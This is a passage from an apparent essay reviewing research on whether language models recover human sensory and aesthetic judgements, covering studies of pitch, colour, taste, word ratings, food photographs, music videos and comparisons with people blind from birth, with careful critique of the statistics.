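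| Kölbel | The work produces the response in the person judging, under favourable conditions | Only as a guide for people with similar tastes |
| Fenoglio | The judge is answerable to others for its claims | No, at any level of agreement |

Hume's requirements are the easiest to turn into an experiment, because researchers can plant a flaw themselves. They could take a good short story and make one small change that damages it, such as adding a sentence in which a child narrator sounds like an adult. They would then ask judge models and practised readers to identify any flaws. Since the researchers know what they changed, they could score the answers without checking whether the judges agree.

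That would test whether a model notices a flaw, but not whether the flaw matters. Hume believed that many people who miss a fine detail can enjoy it once somebody points it out, and the same may hold for faults. The researchers could show ordinary readers the model's complaint and ask whether they now prefer the original story. Other readers would see an equally fluent complaint about an undamaged sentence. If the true complaints changed many more minds than the false ones, the model would have found faults that readers could feel for themselves, but if both changed equally many, it would only have been persuasive. Zheng and colleagues made no such comparison when they showed voters GPT-4's explanations.

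## Ratings of tastes, smells and sounds by models trained on text

A language model can't taste carrot cake, but its training text contains a lot about how carrot cake compares with other foods. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much of people's sensory judgement a model can recover from such text. They compare the problem to arriving on a deserted planet and trying to work out how its inhabitants perceived the world, using only the huge archive of writing they left behind.

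The researchers gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only written descriptions of pairs of stimuli and asked them to rate how similar each pair was, from 0 to 1. Each model rated every pair ten times, and the researchers compared the averages with judgements by people who had heard, seen or tasted the stimuli.

| Sense | Stimuli | What the models received | Best correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
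| Pitch | 25 tones | Frequencies in hertz | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | Decibels | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | Codes for the amounts of red, green and blue | 0.89 |
| Consonants | 16 speech sounds | Phonetic symbols | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | Names, such as "quinine" | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | Names, such as "oboe" | 0.42 |

The models did best on the stimuli they received as numbers, which probably made those tasks easier. The loudness test covered only 71.1 to 74.6 decibels and measured similarity by how often people mistook one tone for another. The difference in decibels between two tones would probably predict most of those mistakes. A model can't compare quinine and artificial sweetener by subtraction, so it has to rely on what people have written about them. The 0.54 for taste is therefore better evidence of what models learn from text than the 0.89 for loudness.

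Marjieh and colleagues collected new ratings for pitch and consonants to check how consistent people were. Ratings from two halves of the group correlated at 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants, so they describe GPT-4's correlations of 0.92 and 0.57 as on par with human performance. This overstates GPT-4's performance on consonants. A whole group's average is less noisy than a half's, so a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of about 0.79 with the whole group, well above GPT-4's score. For pitch, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.97, and GPT-4 came close to it.

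Marjieh and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the sensory information in language, because a better model or prompt might extract more. But the scores may partly reflect other sources of information, since every prompt included three human ratings as examples and GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text. All the models scored above 0.6 on colour, including the two trained only on text, so images can't explain most of that result.

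### How ratings of pairs make a colour wheel

GPT-4's ratings of 23 colours produced a colour wheel when plotted using multidimensional scaling, which places similar colours close together on a map and dissimilar ones far apart. The test did not show any of the models a colour wheel.

Suppose that red and yellow are one unit apart on the map, as are yellow and green, green and blue, and blue and red, while red and green are 1.4 units apart, as are yellow and blue. These colours fit on the corners of a square, with the 1.4-unit pairs on the diagonals. They can't fit on a straight line, because three one-unit steps from red through yellow and green would put blue three units from red. Adding the colours in between rounds the square into a wheel. Wavelengths of light run in a line from violet to red, so the circle comes from people judging violet to be more like red than like green.

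The models generally rated two musical notes as less similar the further apart they were, but similarity rose again at 12 semitones, or one octave, where the frequency doubles. These ratings place the notes on a spiral that makes one full turn per octave, so each C lies directly above the C an octave lower.

The language of the prompt also affected how GPT-4 named colours. Russian has separate everyday words for dark and light blue, and when Marjieh and colleagues asked in Russian, GPT-4 divided the blues much as Russian speakers did. It didn't do this in English, although the colour codes were the same. Its names didn't always match people's. In English, "turquoise" was its usual choice for 46 of 330 colours, compared with 15 for people.

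### From a few tones to thousands of words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable result in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. For about 4,442 words, such as "flower" and "justice", they asked models how much people experience the concept through six senses, including smell and the sense of the body's internal state, and through actions with five parts of the body. They also asked about non-sensory features, such as how pleasant or exciting the concept is.

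For each feature, the researchers tested whether a model's ratings matched a person's ratings less closely than another person's ratings did. Across four models, they found no sign of a poorer match in 16 of 28 comparisons for non-sensory features, 4 of 24 for senses and 2 of 20 for actions. The real decline from non-sensory features to senses and actions may be steeper, because the researchers had far fewer pairs of people for the latter two, which made a poorer match harder to detect.

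GPT-4 produced all six of the good matches on senses and actions. Its average ratings correlated with people's at 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand and arm. The paper's title therefore describes GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which learned from text alone, better than it describes GPT-4. Xu and colleagues suggest that models do worst on actions because people seldom describe their movements, or because understanding actions depends more on having a body.

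The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. Marjieh and colleagues asked how alike a few stimuli were, one sense at a time. Xu and colleagues asked how strongly each of thousands of words involves a given sense. A model could learn from recipes that lemon tastes more like lime than like bread, yet misjudge how much smell contributes to people's idea of a lemon. The sets of models also differed, as only the second study included Google's PaLM and Gemini. The results also conflict less than the titles suggest, because even the best model in the first study was only moderately accurate on taste.

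Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, gave the same 21 models two tasks and found that how well they matched people depended greatly on the question. In the first task, models rated how strongly nouns relate to things such as colour, taste, movement and emotion. The best model reached an average correlation of 0.76 with people, close to the estimated human limit of 0.87. In the second, models listed their associations with abstract words such as "art", and the researchers compared the kinds of association with those in people's lists. No model scored above 0.38, against a human limit above 0.9. Models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. They could often identify a word as involving emotion when asked, but were less likely to mention emotion unprompted.

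### Does training on images help?

Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on visual features and closely related ones, such as touch. Differences in how visual the features were explained about 70% of the variation in these gains. They explained 26% of the variation in the gains of Google's Gemini, which had learned from images, over PaLM, which had not. But the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over the other models was about as large for pitch, taste and consonants as for colour, and they attributed this advantage to better training on text.

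A fairer test compares a text-only model with a version of the same model that has since learned from images. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison using questions such as which fruit has the roughest skin. Across four pairs of models, the image-trained versions scored only 2.3 percentage points higher on average. The best model tested scored 69%, compared with 86% for people. Many of the visual questions involved rotating or folding shapes, so this result doesn't rule out the gains that Xu and colleagues found in ratings of words. The evidence that images help is mixed, and their effect is hard to separate from general improvement between model generations.

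### Invented words

People can associate a word with a sense even if they have never seen the word before. For example, "glitter", "gleam" and "glow" all begin with "gl", and an invented word that begins the same way might also suggest light. In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) tested whether a language model captures such associations.

Researchers used BERT, an older model that turns any string of letters into a list of numbers. They trained a small network to predict people's sensory ratings of about 24,000 real words and phrases from those lists, then used it to rate invented words. It rated "crilollering", for example, as strongly related to hearing. The researchers also showed 281 students groups of seven invented words, and the students picked the three in each group that seemed most related to a given sense or part of the body.

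The correlation between the network's ratings and how often students picked a word was 0.73 for the body's internal state, 0.69 for hearing, 0.56 for vision and 0.54 for taste. The correlations for smell and touch were not significant. Each sense had only 28 words, so the 95% interval for taste is wide, from about 0.21 to 0.76. A correlation for smell needed to reach about 0.37 to be significant, so there could still be a modest one.

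The result for smell is surprising because the network predicted ratings of real words most accurately for smell and taste. Perhaps it did so because most words have little to do with either, so a low rating is usually close. The experiment tests what the form of a word suggests, so both BERT and a student can associate an invented word with food without any information about how that food tastes.

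### Guessing how a meal tastes from a photograph

*FoodSense* (Ishraq, Aarushi and colleagues, 2026) asked 8,382 people to look at photographs of food and rate its likely taste, smell, texture and sound from very bad to very good. The study collected 66,842 sets of ratings for 2,987 photographs. Participants did not eat the food, so their ratings record how good they expected it to be. The earlier studies asked about similarity or the strength of an association instead.

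People agreed weakly with one another. A single rating had a reliability of between 0.10 and 0.19, but an average of about 21 ratings had a reliability of between 0.70 and 0.83. Ishraq and colleagues then trained a model on some of the photographs and tested it on 438 others. The table gives correlations with people's average ratings. The first column of figures can be estimated as the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

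| Expected quality | One random person's rating | Model trained on the ratings | Best model without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Smell | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Texture | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Sound | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The trained model's correlations are low, but about as high as those for one person. Models not trained on people's ratings were clearly worse than one person at predicting smell and texture. A perfect predictor of the average could reach a correlation of about 0.9 for taste, so even the trained model missed much of what people's expectations had in common.

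Ranking these models by average error would have been misleading. One untrained model's ratings for sound were off by 0.31 points on average, compared with 0.58 for the trained model, but the untrained model was worse at identifying which foods people rated higher. Its ratings stayed close to the middle of the scale, which makes large errors rare.

All these models were given the photographs and had also been trained on text, so their scores don't show how much each contributed. Ratings by people who had eaten the meals would show whether the models can predict how the food tastes, and not just how people expect it to taste from a picture.

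### Whether models agree about songs and videos

Some newer models can process sound directly. *Understanding Machine Taste* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether such models agree with one another about music. It used songs by 14 K-pop girl groups. Six versions of audio models compared pairs of songs by the same group, and 28 versions of video models compared pairs of music videos with the sound removed. Every pair appeared in both orders.

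The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the judges produce the same ranking. It ranged from 0.14 to 0.43 for songs and from 0.47 to 0.77 for videos. These figures understate the difference, because fewer models ranked the songs, and W tends to be higher with fewer judges even if they rank at random. Converted to the average correlation between two models, the ranges are −0.04 to 0.31 for songs and 0.45 to 0.76 for videos. One audio model ranked aespa's "Hold On Tight" second among the group's songs, while two others ranked it last.

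The researchers used different models for sound and images, and several of the video models were different sizes of the same system, which may have raised their agreement. The results therefore don't establish that sound is harder to judge than images. The rankings of songs and of their videos were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.06, but that isn't necessarily a fault, since a good song can have a dull video.

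Agreement between models also can't show whether either ranking matches people's taste. The nearest evidence is a comparison of the rankings with early YouTube views for three groups. Videos that the models ranked higher tended to have more views, but the relationship was clearly significant only for aespa. Fans may have watched for the song, which was not part of the video models' input.

### What people blind from birth know about appearance

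People who have never seen colours still learn a lot about how things look. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print. Both groups sorted the cards into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. Values in the last column of the table are higher when sighted people described their piles with the same few words.

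| Sorted by | Correlation between the groups | Ease of putting into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people differed most from sighted people on colour, although colour is the easiest aspect of appearance to describe. If they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have differed least on colour. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer appearance from what kind of animal something is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers, but can't work out that a polar bear is white from knowing that it is a bear. Sighted people grouped polar bears with sheep and swans, but blind people's sorting showed no such group.

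Similar overall knowledge can hide differences in detail. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that blind and sighted people in the study by Kim and colleagues both judged elephants larger than cows, but only sighted people judged bears larger than cows. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* likewise found that the two groups share substantial knowledge but differ in the finer details, most of all for animals.

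*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) compared how sighted people, blind people and a text-only version of GPT-4 judged the number of colours that objects such as a fairy tale book or an instruction manual were likely to have. Sighted people's answers correlated with a separate sighted group's average at 0.72, and blind people's at 0.59. Sighted people's answers correlated with GPT-4's at 0.50, though this figure is probably a little lower because GPT-4 was a single judge rather than a group average.

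Blind participants explained their answers by referring to what the objects were for. One said a fairy tale book would be colourful because colours grab a child's attention. GPT-4 gave similar reasons, but it might have memorised descriptions of such books instead of working out the answer. Language models can store far more facts about colour than people usually do. GPT-4 can report that aardvarks are brown, whereas in earlier work only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white.

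Blind people are an imperfect comparison for models trained only on text. They have bodies and can hear, touch, taste and smell, so they can connect a new description to other experiences. The models have no such experiences, but they have read far more. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. For taste and smell, people born without those senses would be a closer comparison, but none of these studies tested any.

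### Why matching ratings can't reveal a sensation

Language reflects some of the structure of sensory experience, including which colours look alike, which notes sound alike and, less accurately, which flavours people confuse. It also contains many facts from which people can infer how something looks. A model trained on text can therefore help predict sensory judgements, especially if it also learns from people's ratings.

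But similarity ratings record only how sensations relate to each other. Turning the colour wheel halfway round would put red where green had been, yet leave the distances between all the colours the same. Two people whose experiences differed in this way would rate every pair identically, so the ratings can't show what red looks like to either of them. A program could also produce similar ratings by calculating distances between colour codes, and no one would suppose that it sees.

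A poor match with people doesn't prove that a model has no sensations either. People rating photographs of food agreed only weakly with one another, though all of them could presumably taste. These experiments also neither support nor weaken the private-language argument and the acquaintance requirement, which concern what gives words like "delicious" their meaning and who is entitled to use them.

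Asking models about their experience doesn't settle the matter, because their answers conflict. Xu and colleagues asked ChatGPT models how much they experienced things through the senses and got replies that the models had no biological body, so they changed the question to ask about "human beings". But when Hauptman and colleagues asked the text-only GPT-4 why it had given instruction manuals so many colours, its answer began with "Most I've seen".
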